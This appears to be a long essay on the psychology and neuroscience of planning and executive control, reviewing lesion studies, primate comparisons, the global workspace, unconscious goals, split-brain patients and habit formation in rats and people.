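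But Duncan and colleagues also found goal neglect in some healthy people, especially those with low scores on intelligence tests. Many such people hold jobs and bring up children. Either they need little of this ability in everyday life, or their surroundings prompt them to act on their goals. The second seems likely, because *Attention, intelligence and the frontal lobes* (Duncan, 1995) links goal neglect to new tasks and to situations with few prompts, and everyday life offers familiar tasks and clear prompts, such as a pan boiling over.

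*Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* notes that people make more errors as a new task gains rules, and that even rules they know are irrelevant for now can cause errors. If someone explains four procedures to Ruth and tells her to use only one today, she may skip a step she would have remembered if she had heard only about that procedure. She would then be having trouble picking out the right part of the instructions as well as remembering it.

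### The multiple-demand network

Duncan traces these abilities to the *multiple-demand network*, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that become active in many kinds of demanding task, including remembering, switching attention and stopping a response. He links the network to *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems when past learning helps little. Psychologists usually measure fluid intelligence with puzzles, such as choosing the shape that completes a pattern.

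*Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (Woolgar, Parr and colleagues, 2010) reports on 80 patients with damage to limited areas of the cortex. Only damage within the network predicted how much fluid intelligence a patient had lost.

Some language regions lie beside the multiple-demand network, so damage to them might have been responsible instead. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues reanalysed data from the same 80 patients, using maps of both systems based on scans of healthy people. The correlation between damage and the change in fluid intelligence was −0.30 for the multiple-demand network and 0.04 for the language regions. Damage to the language regions did predict how many words beginning with a given letter the patients could produce. So adults don't seem to need the language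 system to solve new puzzles, though children may need language to learn how. However, a correlation of −0.30 is modest, accounting for about 9 per cent of the variation among patients.

In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) tested 227 patients and reached a different conclusion about which brain regions matter for fluid intelligence. Patients with right frontal damage averaged 6.5 out of 12 on a pattern puzzle test, compared with 7.7 for those with left frontal damage and 8.7 for healthy people. Patients with damage elsewhere did about as well as healthy people. Damage to the multiple-demand network as a whole made no reliable difference to scores.

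Cipolotti and colleagues may have missed an effect of damage to the network, though, because they measured what share of each lesion fell within it. By this measure, a 5-millilitre lesion wholly within the network scores 100 per cent, while a 40-millilitre lesion half within it scores 50 per cent, despite destroying four times as much of the network. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out a role for the network, and damage to one part of it, in the right frontal lobe, did predict performance.

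In *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) tested 247 patients and again found that a right frontal network mattered, this time for analogies and logical deductions as well as pattern puzzles. Patients with right frontal damage were worse than those with left frontal damage at recognising when a question has no definite answer. For example, if Ruth is taller than both her flatmate and her lab partner, we can't tell which of those two is taller.

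Both sides accept that frontal damage can impair people's ability to deal with new problems. Ruth relied on that ability when she missed her exams, so the executive hypothesis gains some support whichever map is right. But solving puzzles for a few minutes, with a goal set by an examiner, isn't the same as leading a coherent life. The puzzles also don't measure everything the executive does in the laboratory. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that frontal patients did worse on the Stroop task even after adjustment for fluid intelligence.

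Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, tested whether damage to the network also explains failures at more lifelike tasks. They asked 32 patients and 30 healthy people to imagine a job interview at a hotel. Each person had nine minutes to divide evenly among three sorting jobs, such as putting name tags in alphabetical order. The clock on the table faced away from them, so they had to remember to check it. Healthy people missed an even split by an average of 158 seconds in total, and patients by 335. Spending nearly six minutes on one job and just over a minute and a half on each of the others would give an error of about 335 seconds.

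In another test, the patients had to switch between judging pictures and judging words. They took about two-thirds of a second longer to switch after twelve turns at one task than after four, while healthy people were no slower after twelve turns than after four. Getting stuck in this way could explain why Shallice and Burgess's patients stayed too long on one task.

Differences in fluid intelligence did not account for the patients' difficulties. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted their fluid intelligence but not their performance on the lifelike tasks. The patients who did worst had damage in many different places. Doing badly on one lifelike task mostly did not predict doing badly on another. Smith and colleagues suggest that such tasks combine so many processes that damage almost anywhere can disrupt them.

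If they are right, Shallice and Burgess's errands do not test the executive alone, and even a few minutes of shopping uses much of the brain. That favours the subsystem hypothesis, though a study of 32 patients could easily have missed a moderate effect of damage to the network. Failure after damage also doesn't show how much the damaged part normally contributes, since people can need a part that does only a little of the work.

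### The accountant who could not choose a restaurant

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR, a successful accountant who was married with children when surgeons removed a brain tumour and with it much of the underside and lower middle of both frontal lobes. His intelligence remained well above average, and he passed the standard tests of frontal function. But he lost one job after another, went bankrupt in a business he had been warned about, and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. He would compare the menus, seating and atmosphere, drive over to see how busy each place was, and still not decide.

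After frontal damage, a man known as EVR could no longer run his life, which at first looks like strong support for the executive hypothesis. On another reading, he could still plan but had lost the ability to value one outcome over another. The damage included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where activity tracked how much dieters wanted each food.

Jeffrey Saver and Damasio (1991) found support for this reading when they gave EVR a series of social problems to think through. He could come up with solutions and predict their consequences at least as well as healthy people, but this didn't lead him to a sensible choice.

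Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1994) studied EVR and similar patients with a card game. Two decks paid $100 a card but carried penalties, so ten cards lost the player a net $250. The other two paid $50 a card but had smaller penalties, so ten cards gained a net $250. Healthy people gradually moved to the second pair. Patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to the first pair, as if they gave little weight to future losses.

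Patients with ventromedial damage may instead do badly at that game mainly because they have trouble unlearning a preference. The bad decks pay well at first, so players come to like them and then have to change their minds. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, the patients did as well as healthy people.

Fellows and Farah (2007) later tested the coherence of people's preferences by asking them to choose between pairs of foods, colours and famous people. Patients with ventromedial damage contradicted themselves more often than others did. Someone might choose apples over pears, pears over grapes, and then grapes over apples. Patients with frontal damage elsewhere did not show this problem. So at least one simple kind of coherence seems to depend more on a region that represents value than on the lateral areas that researchers usually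 credit with control.

EVR therefore resembles the altered Ruth who has a strong executive but little else to keep her at university. The subsystem hypothesis implies that she would drop out, and EVR did something similar several times. A defender of the executive could fairly answer that knowing when to stop comparing restaurants is also a form of control. But EVR had no temptation to override when he was choosing where to eat, so the valuation reading seems to fit him better.

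Valuing a goal and staying committed to it may also depend on the same region. Eleanor Holton and colleagues (2024) included patients with brain damage in their research on people who stick to a goal when they should switch. Those with ventromedial damage were less committed and did better than healthy people, who persisted for too long. Weaker commitment is an advantage in a game where better options keep appearing, but it could make it much harder to finish a four-year degree.

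### Apes, children and patience

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave a long series of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tests about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a tool, the children and chimpanzees did about equally well. On social tests, such as learning a solution by watching someone or following a person's gaze, the children succeeded about three-quarters of the time, and the apes succeeded about a third of the time.

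The children were far ahead of the apes only at learning from and understanding others. If a stronger executive were the first thing to separate people from apes, we might expect the children to do better on the physical tests too. But a two-year-old's frontal lobes are far from mature, and two-year-olds don't make long-term plans, so the executive could still account for much of the difference between adult humans and adult apes.

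Herrmann and colleagues (2015) later compared the self-control of chimpanzees with that of children aged three and six. The three-year-olds were much like the chimpanzees at resisting an immediate reward and at stopping an action that had worked before. The six-year-olds had better control than either group. The improvement with age fits the slow growth of the prefrontal cortex, but adults have also had three more years to teach the six-year-olds to wait.

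Alexandra Rosati and colleagues (2007) found that chimpanzees can be more patient than people. They let chimpanzees and adult humans choose between two pieces of food now and six after two minutes. The chimpanzees waited in 72 per cent of trials, and the people in 19 per cent. People were more willing to wait when the reward was money.

The result shows that waiting for a larger reward isn't uniquely human, but it doesn't show that chimpanzees have stronger executives. A university student can buy a snack whenever she likes, so four extra sweets may not be worth two minutes of her time. An animal may also wait simply because it values the larger reward more, with nothing to override, so waiting is a poor measure of the executive.

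Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) used a simpler measure on 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes their two tasks. In one, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then saw it moved and had to search the new place. In the other, it learned to reach food through the open end of an opaque cylinder. The researchers then replaced this with a transparent cylinder, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall. Species with larger brains did better, and the size of their social groups made little difference.

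Later work makes this result harder to interpret:

- *Self-control has a social role in primates* reanalyses the data and finds that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the first task. The link with brain size also held only among them.
- *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds match great apes at the cylinder task with far smaller brains.
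- *Inhibitory control in teleost fish* describes an experiment in which guppies did about as well on a version of the cylinder task as most of the mammals and birds, though monkeys and apes clearly beat them.

If guppies can pass the cylinder task, it probably doesn't require much of an executive. The bird study also distinguishes holding back a movement from declining a small reward now for a larger one later, and an animal may be good at one and poor at the other. Parrots, for example, have done badly on the cylinder task, though *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* lists them with great apes and crows among the animals that tolerate long delays for a better reward. Both abilities fall far short of what finishing a degree requires, because the animals never have to keep a goal in mind for weeks while the food is out of sight.

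### Is the human prefrontal cortex unusually large?

*The prefrontal cortex* cites figures by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann showing that the prefrontal cortex makes up 29 per cent of the surface of the human cortex, 17 per cent of the chimpanzee's and 11.5 per cent of the rhesus monkey's. These figures seem to suggest that the large human brain has a large central executive.

But the prefrontal cortex takes up a growing share of the cortex as primate brains get larger, so humans would have a high proportion even if nothing special had happened in their evolution. Suppose a chimpanzee has 17 units of prefrontal cortex and 83 units of other cortex, people have three times as much other cortex (249 units), and the prefrontal cortex grows in proportion to the rest of the cortex raised to the power 1.2. People would then have 17 × 3^1.2 ≈ 64 units of prefrontal cortex, or about 20 per cent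 of the total. To reach 29 per cent, the power would have to be about 1.6. These powers are only illustrative, but researchers are arguing over the same kind of question. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains that if humans have more prefrontal cortex than the trend predicts, natural selection probably favoured that region in particular.

*The prefrontal cortex* describes work by Jeroen Smaers and colleagues, who found that the prefrontal cortex expanded much more in great apes than in other primates, and most of all in humans. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, however, reports that the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains and is remarkable mainly for its total number of neurons.

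Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers draw the comparison. *Imaging evolution of the primate brain* notes that the prefrontal cortex scales differently in apes and monkeys, so its expected size depends on which species are used to set the trend. Researchers also define the region differently. *The prefrontal cortex* puts the region's share of human cortical neurons at 8 per cent. Figures in *The uniqueness of the human brain* imply about 29 per cent, but they include areas involved in preparing movements, which other researchers leave out.

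Even if the human prefrontal cortex is unusually large, that doesn't show that people have an unusually strong executive. The prefrontal cortex includes the ventromedial area, so a larger one could mean better valuation, better control or both. *A Brain for Speech* says that the prefrontal cortex seems to have expanded along with higher areas in the parietal and temporal lobes. That would fit a stronger executive, since the multiple-demand network includes parietal regions, but it would fit more capable subsystems just as well. A larger brain may also do new things without any new part. *Phylogenetic comparative analysis of the cerebello-cerebral system in 34 species* speculates that some distinctive human abilities may come from extreme versions of trends that all primates share.

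### Ambition without a grand plan

People dominate the planet and chimpanzees don't. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that for humanity to take over the world, many people only had to extend their own influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further than their neighbours. In his view, nobody had to devise a strategy lasting centuries, so human dominance doesn't show what long-term planning can do.

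Ngo also points out that evolution gave people useful short-term drives, including a drive towards power. This makes it hard to tell how much of their pursuit of influence comes from reasoning about what influence is good for. A man who saves money may have worked out that he will need it when he is old, or he may just like having it.

The argument works well against anyone who infers a far-sighted planner from humanity's success, but it is less informative about what each inventor or explorer needed. Someone who sets out across a sea has to pack food before she is hungry, and that may take a central executive. Chimpanzees also compete for rank but don't build ships, so an appetite for influence can't by itself explain why humans do.

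A better candidate may be the human habit of building on what others have worked out. One proposal is that people copy planning itself from one another, as many separate patterns of behaviour with no general planning ability behind them. People who happened to follow useful patterns did well and gained status, so others imitated them, and over thousands of years the patterns people shared became more effective for reaching goals. For example, a teenager comparing universities may appear to be planning her future when she is mostly doing what people her age do.

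The proposal starts from a real puzzle about learning. If someone orders a cake a week in advance, the reward arrives so late that her brain will struggle to connect it with the order. She could have learned to order early by copying other people, but she could also know how bakeries work and predict the cake without ever having ordered one. The proposal rests largely on introspection and needs evidence that people seldom make such predictions themselves.

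Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed that children will copy steps that do nothing. Young chimpanzees and children watched someone open a box to get a reward, making some pointless pokes with a stick in the process. When the box was transparent and they could see that the pokes had no effect, the chimpanzees mostly left them out, but the children still copied them. This fits Herrmann's finding that young children excel at social learning, and it means that a person can learn a useful procedure before understanding it.

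Copying could therefore explain much of the difference between people and other apes, even if people do not have a much stronger executive. It explains less well how people deal with new obstacles. Ruth could have copied her request for a deferral from another student, but some student had to be the first to ask for one. That student may still have copied the idea from another setting, such as a tenant asking for more time to pay the rent.

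## Whether the mind has one planner or several

Whoever first asked an exams office for a deferral had to work something out, even if she borrowed the idea from a tenant. Distributed theories don't specify how much of that work a single subsystem could do. If several parts of Ruth can each predict events and plan towards their own goals, she resembles a committee of planners. If only one part can plan, the others can influence it but can't plan ways around it.

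Readers of *Managed vs unmanaged agency* argued in the comments over whether the mind has one planner or several. The post treats goals as agents that manage other agents. For example, someone who wants caffeine decides on coffee and starts a sub-process to get it. If the coffee machine is broken, the wider process settles for tea, and the sub-process should stop pushing for a trip to the coffee shop.

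Mateusz Bagiński, whose interests include the theory of agents, objected that making dinner doesn't feel like creating a second agent. He thinks that roughly one system works backwards from outcomes to choices, and that the goal in its "goal slot" changes. In his view, other goals mostly serve as checks on whether pursuing the current one would set them back too much. Seth Herd, who researched computational cognitive neuroscience until the end of 2022, agreed. He argued that strategising depends heavily on the global workspace and that the brain can strategise about only one goal at a time.

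Suppose Ruth is planning her revision and gets hungry. Hunger takes over the slot, she plans a meal, and after eating she goes back to the revision plan. On the goal-slot view, her hunger competed for her attention the whole time, but it never planned ways to interrupt her revision so that she would eat sooner.

One critic flatly disbelieved this, arguing that the brain must have older systems that rate goals in parallel. Herd conceded that goals compete in parallel and that a lot of powerful computation goes on in the background. He denied only that a goal outside the slot carries out complex, multi-step reasoning on its own behalf. Bagiński guessed that drives do perhaps a thousand times less modelling and planning than the person.

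The one-planner view is therefore a middle position, with one planning process and many sources of goals. *Inner alignment in the brain* likewise describes a general-purpose algorithm for learning and planning, which older parts of the brain direct. A single planner partly fits the executive hypothesis, but it makes plans for whichever goal is currently active, and may be as competent at planning a binge as at planning how to finish a degree.

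Herd said that all the evidence for his view was indirect, and he cited no experiments. He also set a demanding standard for "scheming", which makes his claim hard to refute, because he can attribute any simple influence to learned association. A fair test would be whether an unconscious process can get past a new obstacle by combining steps that the person has never combined before.

### Self-deception

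The critics' best example was self-deception. One critic pointed out that people often seek status or protect their self-image while barely aware that they are doing so, and saw this as a clear case of strategic conflict between goals.

The story of the hurried pizza looks like another such case, though the one-planner side seems to have raised it, as an example of goals that scheme by taking turns. The narrator felt an urge to hurry, and some part of the narrator's mind seems to have foreseen where thinking about the price would lead. The urge disappeared when the narrator promised to buy the pizza anyway if it still seemed worth having after some thought. That could be a successful negotiation with a subagent. But perhaps thoughts about money had become unpleasant because they usually ended with no pizza, and the promise removed the unpleasantness. Herd explains a similar case this way.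 If forceful comments on a website have brought him painful replies, he may feel an urge to close the page without any part of him having planned to avoid them.

George Quattrone and Amos Tversky (1984) produced self-deception in the laboratory. They asked 38 students to keep an arm in very cold water for as long as they could bear, before and after exercise. In between, they told some of the students that people with healthy hearts can stand the cold for longer after exercise, and told the others the reverse. Twenty-seven changed their times in the direction that would suggest a healthy heart, but only 9 of them admitted to having tried. Some of the rest may have been too embarrassed to admit it, but any who were sincere were pursuing a goal they didn't know they had. However, keeping an arm in the water for slightly more or less time hardly requires a plan.

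More elaborate self-deception may not require a planner either. Herd notes that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, operates at several stages of thought and so compounds. Suppose Ruth's flatmate half wants to leave university. His wish affects what he looks up, notices and remembers, how he weighs it, and when he stops thinking. If each of these five stages independently multiplies the odds that he decides to leave by 1.5, even odds become about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent. A friend watching him decide might well suspect a plan, though no stage involved any foresight.

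*Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* describes a simulation in which simple subagents pull a moving figure towards three green circles and away from a red one. The figure makes whichever movement offers the most immediate satisfaction. If its aversion to the red circle is strong enough, it never reaches the green circle near it, even though the subagent pulling it there still exists. Many people avoid their tax returns in the same way. The essay adds that a clever person can get round an aversion by inventing an intermediate goal, which these subagents can't do.

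Herd also allows that the whole person may scheme for a goal while it occupies the slot, and then forget having done so. Ruth might delete the contractor's number in October and be unable to remember, in June, why she no longer has it. She would have planned this consciously, though by June it would look like sabotage by a hidden part of her. This makes the view even harder to test in everyday life, because we rarely have a record of what someone was thinking months earlier.

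### Two tasks in a queue

The best evidence that people can't plan two things at once comes from tasks much simpler than planning. Suppose a person hears a tone and has to say whether it is high or low. A moment later she sees a letter and has to press the matching key. The shorter the gap between tone and letter, the longer she takes to respond to the letter. Psychologists call this delay the *psychological refractory period*.

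The usual explanation divides each task into perceiving the stimulus, selecting a response and making the response. The brain can perceive the letter while it deals with the tone, but it can't select a response to the letter until it has selected one for the tone. Suppose, for illustration, that perception takes 100 milliseconds, selection 200 and movement 100. If the two stimuli appear together, the participant has perceived the letter after 100 milliseconds, but she is still selecting a response to the tone until 300. Selecting a response to the letter and pressing the key take another 300, so she responds to the letter after 600 milliseconds instead of the usual 400.

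Suppose a dim letter takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive. This explanation predicts that the delay will slow her down when the letter appears well after the tone, but not when the two appear together, because then she does the extra perceiving while she would have been waiting anyway.

| Gap between tone and letter | Response time, clear letter | Response time, dim letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 600 ms | 600 ms |
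| 100 ms | 500 ms | 500 ms |
| 300 ms | 400 ms | 450 ms |

Harold Pashler and James Johnston (1989) ran an experiment of this kind and found that dimness mattered much less at short gaps, as the explanation predicts. So perception seems to run in parallel while people choose their responses one at a time. *Von Neumann's Formulation of Quantum Theory and the Role of Mind*, a paper mostly about an unrelated and very speculative theory, quotes Pashler's later conclusion that retrieving a memory goes through the same bottleneck. If so, Ruth can't recall her degree while deciding how to answer the contractor.

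David Meyer and David Kieras (1997) disputed that the brain is incapable of selecting two responses at once. They argued that people may postpone the second response as a strategy, because experimenters usually tell them to prioritize the first. It seems reasonable to expect that if choosing two key presses at once is hard, making two plans at once is harder, but this is an extrapolation from tasks that take less than a second.

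Another argument for a single planner relies on how little information people's actions convey. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people act at about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing or playing a video game. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure measures how much a person reduces uncertainty about a task's outcome each second. A fast typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each letter conveys only about one bit. Hitting a key harder conveys no additional information because it doesn't change the text. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second. They describe a fast "outer" brain that processes this input and a slow "inner" brain that does one thing at a time.

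*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that researchers contest the figure of 10 bits. Even if the figure is right, it measures output, and slow output is compatible with a great deal of internal planning, which several subsystems could be doing in parallel.

### The global workspace

Herd's argument depends on the global workspace, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s and Stanislas Dehaene and others later developed into a theory of the brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously in parallel, each handling its own material, such as faces, word meanings or the position of a hand. Their products compete until one becomes strong enough that a network of long-range connections, much of it in the frontal and parietal lobes, suddenly amplifies and sustains it. Dehaene calls this *ignition*. The winning content then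 becomes available to all the other processes at once, so the person can describe, remember or reason about it. The theory holds that being conscious of something consists in this availability.

If Ruth half hears her phone while reading, a process may identify the ringtone without the rest of her brain using that information. If the sound enters the workspace, she can recall that the contractor promised to call, compare his offer with her plans and decide not to answer. *The Tensor Brain* (2021) describes the workspace as holding only one or a few items at a time, though its contents can change quickly.

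A planner needs something like this, because a plan to postpone exams combines facts about illness, dates, rules and money, and no specialised process has all of them. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) goes further and argues that symbolic thought has to be serial. A symbol must mean the same thing whether it is seen or heard, so all symbols have to pass through a shared pathway, which can combine them in only one way at a time. The need for a shared format is plausible, but it doesn't follow that only one train of thought can use it at a time, since two people who share a language can think different things at once.

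The workspace also isn't a planner. Several planners could take turns using it and keep working between turns. Herd needs the stronger claim that a process can't plan while it lacks access to the workspace.

The Cogitate Consortium tested global workspace theory, though not this claim, in a large experiment published in 2025. Supporters of the theory and of a rival, integrated information theory, agreed in advance on what each predicted, and neutral laboratories did the tests. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with how far a system's parts form an integrated whole, and expects to find it mainly at the back of the cortex. The laboratories recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

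The results did not support some of each theory's predictions. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, since each changes what the person is conscious of. The researchers mostly did not find the second burst. They could tell from prefrontal activity which category of picture a person was seeing, but not which way a face was turned, although the person could see that clearly. The rival theory predicted sustained synchrony among areas at the back of the cortex, which the researchers did not find either.

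These results are a problem for workspace theory as an account of what people see. They have little bearing on planning, because all that participants had to plan was pressing a button when a particular picture appeared. Even if the theory is wrong about consciousness, people are still slow to respond to a letter that closely follows a tone.

*A temporal access code to consciousness?* (2017) cites two psychologists who would object to Herd's argument on different grounds. Max Velmans suggested that almost all mental processes are unconscious or preconscious and that consciousness is a by-product. John Kihlstrom warned against identifying consciousness with any particular function, including problem-solving. If either is right, some planning may happen outside awareness, and experimenters should be able to detect it.

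### Goals that people don't know they have

John Bargh and colleagues (2001) claimed to have triggered a goal in people without their awareness. They gave students a word search that contained either neutral words or words about achievement, such as "succeed" and "strive". In later puzzles, the students who had seen the achievement words found more answers. In another experiment, the researchers told students over an intercom to stop working, and secretly filmed them. Of those who had seen the achievement words, 57 per cent carried on, compared with 22 per cent of the others. The students did not connect their efforts with the word search. Such research is the main support for the Selfish Goal model's claim that goals can guide people without their knowledge.

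Christine Harris, Pashler and colleagues (2013) repeated the word-search experiment twice, with 98 people and then with 66, and found no effect either time. In the first attempt, the people who had seen achievement words did slightly worse.

Other results are more favourable. Evan Weingarten and colleagues (2016) combined 133 studies that tried to influence people's behaviour with words they saw in passing, and found an average effect of about 0.35 standard deviations, with larger effects when the goal mattered to the person. With an effect of that size, someone who had seen the relevant words would outdo someone who had not about 60 per cent of the time. The true effect is probably smaller, since journals favour positive results, as they did with ego depletion. Keith Payne and colleagues (2016) found in six experiments, some preregistered, that people were more likely to bet in a gambling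 game just after a word such as "wager" had flashed up. Amanda Shantz and Gary Latham (2009) found that call-centre staff raised more money when their instructions included a photograph of a woman winning a race, and later repeated the result in other call centres.

Words and pictures can probably nudge people towards a goal, though less reliably than psychologists once believed. None of these studies shows that a goal can produce plans by itself. A fundraiser who tries harder because of a photograph still has to think of what to say to the donor, and presumably does so consciously. The photograph may have changed which goal she pursued, or how strongly.

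Research by Hans Marien and colleagues (2012) fits this interpretation. They flashed words too briefly for people to see, to activate goals such as socialising, and then gave them an unrelated task that required concentration. People did worse at the task, as if the hidden goal were using capacity they needed for it. If separate planners pursued unconscious goals with their own resources, the task should not have suffered. But this research uses the same sort of priming as the experiments that failed to replicate, so it can't count for much until other researchers repeat it.

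### Sleeping on it

Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2006) claimed that people choose better between complicated options when they don't think about them. Participants read about four cars, one of which had the most good features. Some then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams meant to occupy conscious thought. With four features per car, the thinkers did better. With twelve, more than half of the distracted group chose the best car, while the thinkers did about as well as guessing.

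Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 399 people and found no advantage for distraction. They also reviewed earlier studies and found that the apparent advantage came mostly from small ones. People in the original experiment may have formed an impression of each car as they read, rather than weighing the 48 facts while distracted. If so, the distracted group had nothing left to work out, and the thinkers merely talked themselves out of a good first impression.

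There is better evidence that a break helps people solve problems. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod (2009) combined 117 studies and found that people did somewhat better, on average, after putting a problem aside. The improvement might come from powerful background computation, as the critics in the forum exchange could argue, but a break also gives people time to forget a bad approach. Ruth may solve Monday's problem on Tuesday because she has stopped trying to use the wrong equation.

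Choosing a car also isn't planning, even when the choice is complicated. The participants were given all the options, and everyone in this dispute accepts that parallel processes can do work like adding up good and bad features.

### Two hemispheres

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Each hemisphere then receives information mainly from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people only the left hemisphere can speak.

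Joseph LeDoux, Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues (1977) studied a teenager known as P.S., whose right hemisphere understood some language but couldn't speak. When they asked what job he wanted, he said "draftsman". When they showed the key words of the question only to his right hemisphere, his left hand arranged Scrabble tiles to spell "automobile race". In another test, they showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. His right hand picked a picture of a chicken and his left hand a picture of a shovel. Asked to explain, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, hadn't seen the snow and made up a reason without hesitating.

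After split-brain surgery, P.S. seemed to have two different ambitions. This doesn't show that everybody has several planners, because the surgery may have created the second one, just as cutting a flatworm in half makes two worms out of one. It is also unclear whether P.S. had two planners even after the surgery, since naming a job doesn't require any idea of how to get it. His explanation about the chicken shed is more relevant to the rest of us. It shows that people can confidently explain actions whose causes they don't know, so their reports are weak evidence about how many planners they have.

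Split-brain patients mostly behave like one person. Some have conflicts between their hands soon after the operation, such as one hand undoing buttons the other has just done up, but these usually fade. Steven Luck and colleagues (1989) found that patients searched a display about twice as fast when the items were spread across both halves of the visual field, so the hemispheres could search in parallel. This doesn't seem to extend to acting. *Quantum Physics in Neuroscience and Psychology*, another paper on the speculative theory that draws on Pashler, reports from his book that patients show the ordinary bottleneck even when the two tasks seem to involve different hemispheres.

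Surprisingly, cutting the main link between the hemispheres leaves the queue intact. Perhaps the queue forms in a structure that the surgeons didn't cut, such as the basal ganglia, which already choose between bids. If so, the bottleneck in these experiments is a limit on starting actions, and is weaker evidence about planning than Herd would need. Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients who could report what appeared anywhere in the visual field, with either hand or in speech, yet couldn't compare items on opposite sides. Other researchers suspect that the patients passed hints between the hemispheres, for example by small eye movements.

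### Two steps without awareness

Sackur and Dehaene (2009) came closest to testing whether people can chain steps together outside the workspace. Participants had to add two to a digit and say whether the result was larger or smaller than five. If the digit was 4, the correct answer was "larger", because the sum is 6, but someone who skipped the addition would say "smaller". When the digits appeared too briefly for participants to see, they still did better than chance at single steps but couldn't do the two in sequence.

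Asael Sklar and colleagues (2012) reported the opposite. They showed sums such as 9 − 3 − 4 to one eye while flashing bright patterns to the other, which kept people from being aware of the sums. People then read the answer, 2, aloud slightly faster than other numbers. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann (2018) reanalysed the data, found only weak evidence for the effect, and pointed to a failed replication.

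Nobody seems to have convincingly shown even two-step arithmetic without awareness, let alone planning. Herd's position has not been refuted, but these experiments may not test his critics' view fairly. An unseen digit leaves a faint trace that fades within a second or so, while a background planner, if there is one, would surely work on matters the person knows well and cares about for weeks. Nobody has found a good way to test for that. Researchers would have to give people a new problem that takes several steps, keep them from consciously thinking about it for days, and check whether they began to act on a solution before they could describe one. The main difficulty is keeping people from thinking about a problem they care about.

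If people do have only one planner, their choices depend heavily on which goal it is serving at the time. When the contractor rang with his second offer, Ruth was thinking about her degree, so she worked out how to turn him down politely. If she had just opened her bank statement, she might have used the same planning ability to work out how soon she could start.

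## How practice and novelty shift control

In her first week at university, Ruth found the engineering building by studying a map and working out where to turn. By spring, she walked there out of habit while thinking about lunch. Whether planning or habit controls her behaviour therefore depends partly on how well she knows the task. Psychologists have tried to measure when control passes from planning to habit, and much of what they know comes from experiments on rats.

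### Does the rat still want the food?

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food pellets looks as if it is pressing in order to eat. But it might press only because pressing has brought food before. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the *outcome-devaluation test* to tell these apart:

1. The rat learns to press the lever for pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the researchers spoil the pellets' appeal, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them.
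3. They return the rat to the lever and count its presses. The lever no longer delivers anything, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now brings something it dislikes.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, review experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food and then stopped wanting the food. After moderate training, the rats pressed less, as expected if they were pressing to get the food, but after extensive training with one lever and one food, they kept pressing, as expected if pressing had become a habit.

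Long practice doesn't always make behaviour insensitive to a reward's value. Rats trained extensively to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another still work less for a food that has been devalued. Even after long practice, rats also seem to stop visiting the food tray, the last step before eating, when the food is devalued, though the evidence for this is weaker.

Brain damage can separate the two kinds of control. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, part of the basal ganglia, keep responding to devaluation however long they train. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, ignore devaluation even after moderate training. When researchers switched off a neighbouring area, the infralimbic cortex, in overtrained rats, they began responding to devaluation again. So the overtrained rats still knew that pressing brings food, but had stopped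 acting on that knowledge.

### Habits are hard to produce in people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) seemed to find the same shift in people. Participants spent either one or three days pressing keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to show that practice has this effect, all of them failures. In one, 74 students learned to press a left or right pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the matching wrist. Some had 6 practice trials and others 99. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist and told the students so. If practice breeds habits, the students with more practice should have pressed the useless pedal more often, but they didn't. Two of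 the other attempts used Tricomi's own task.

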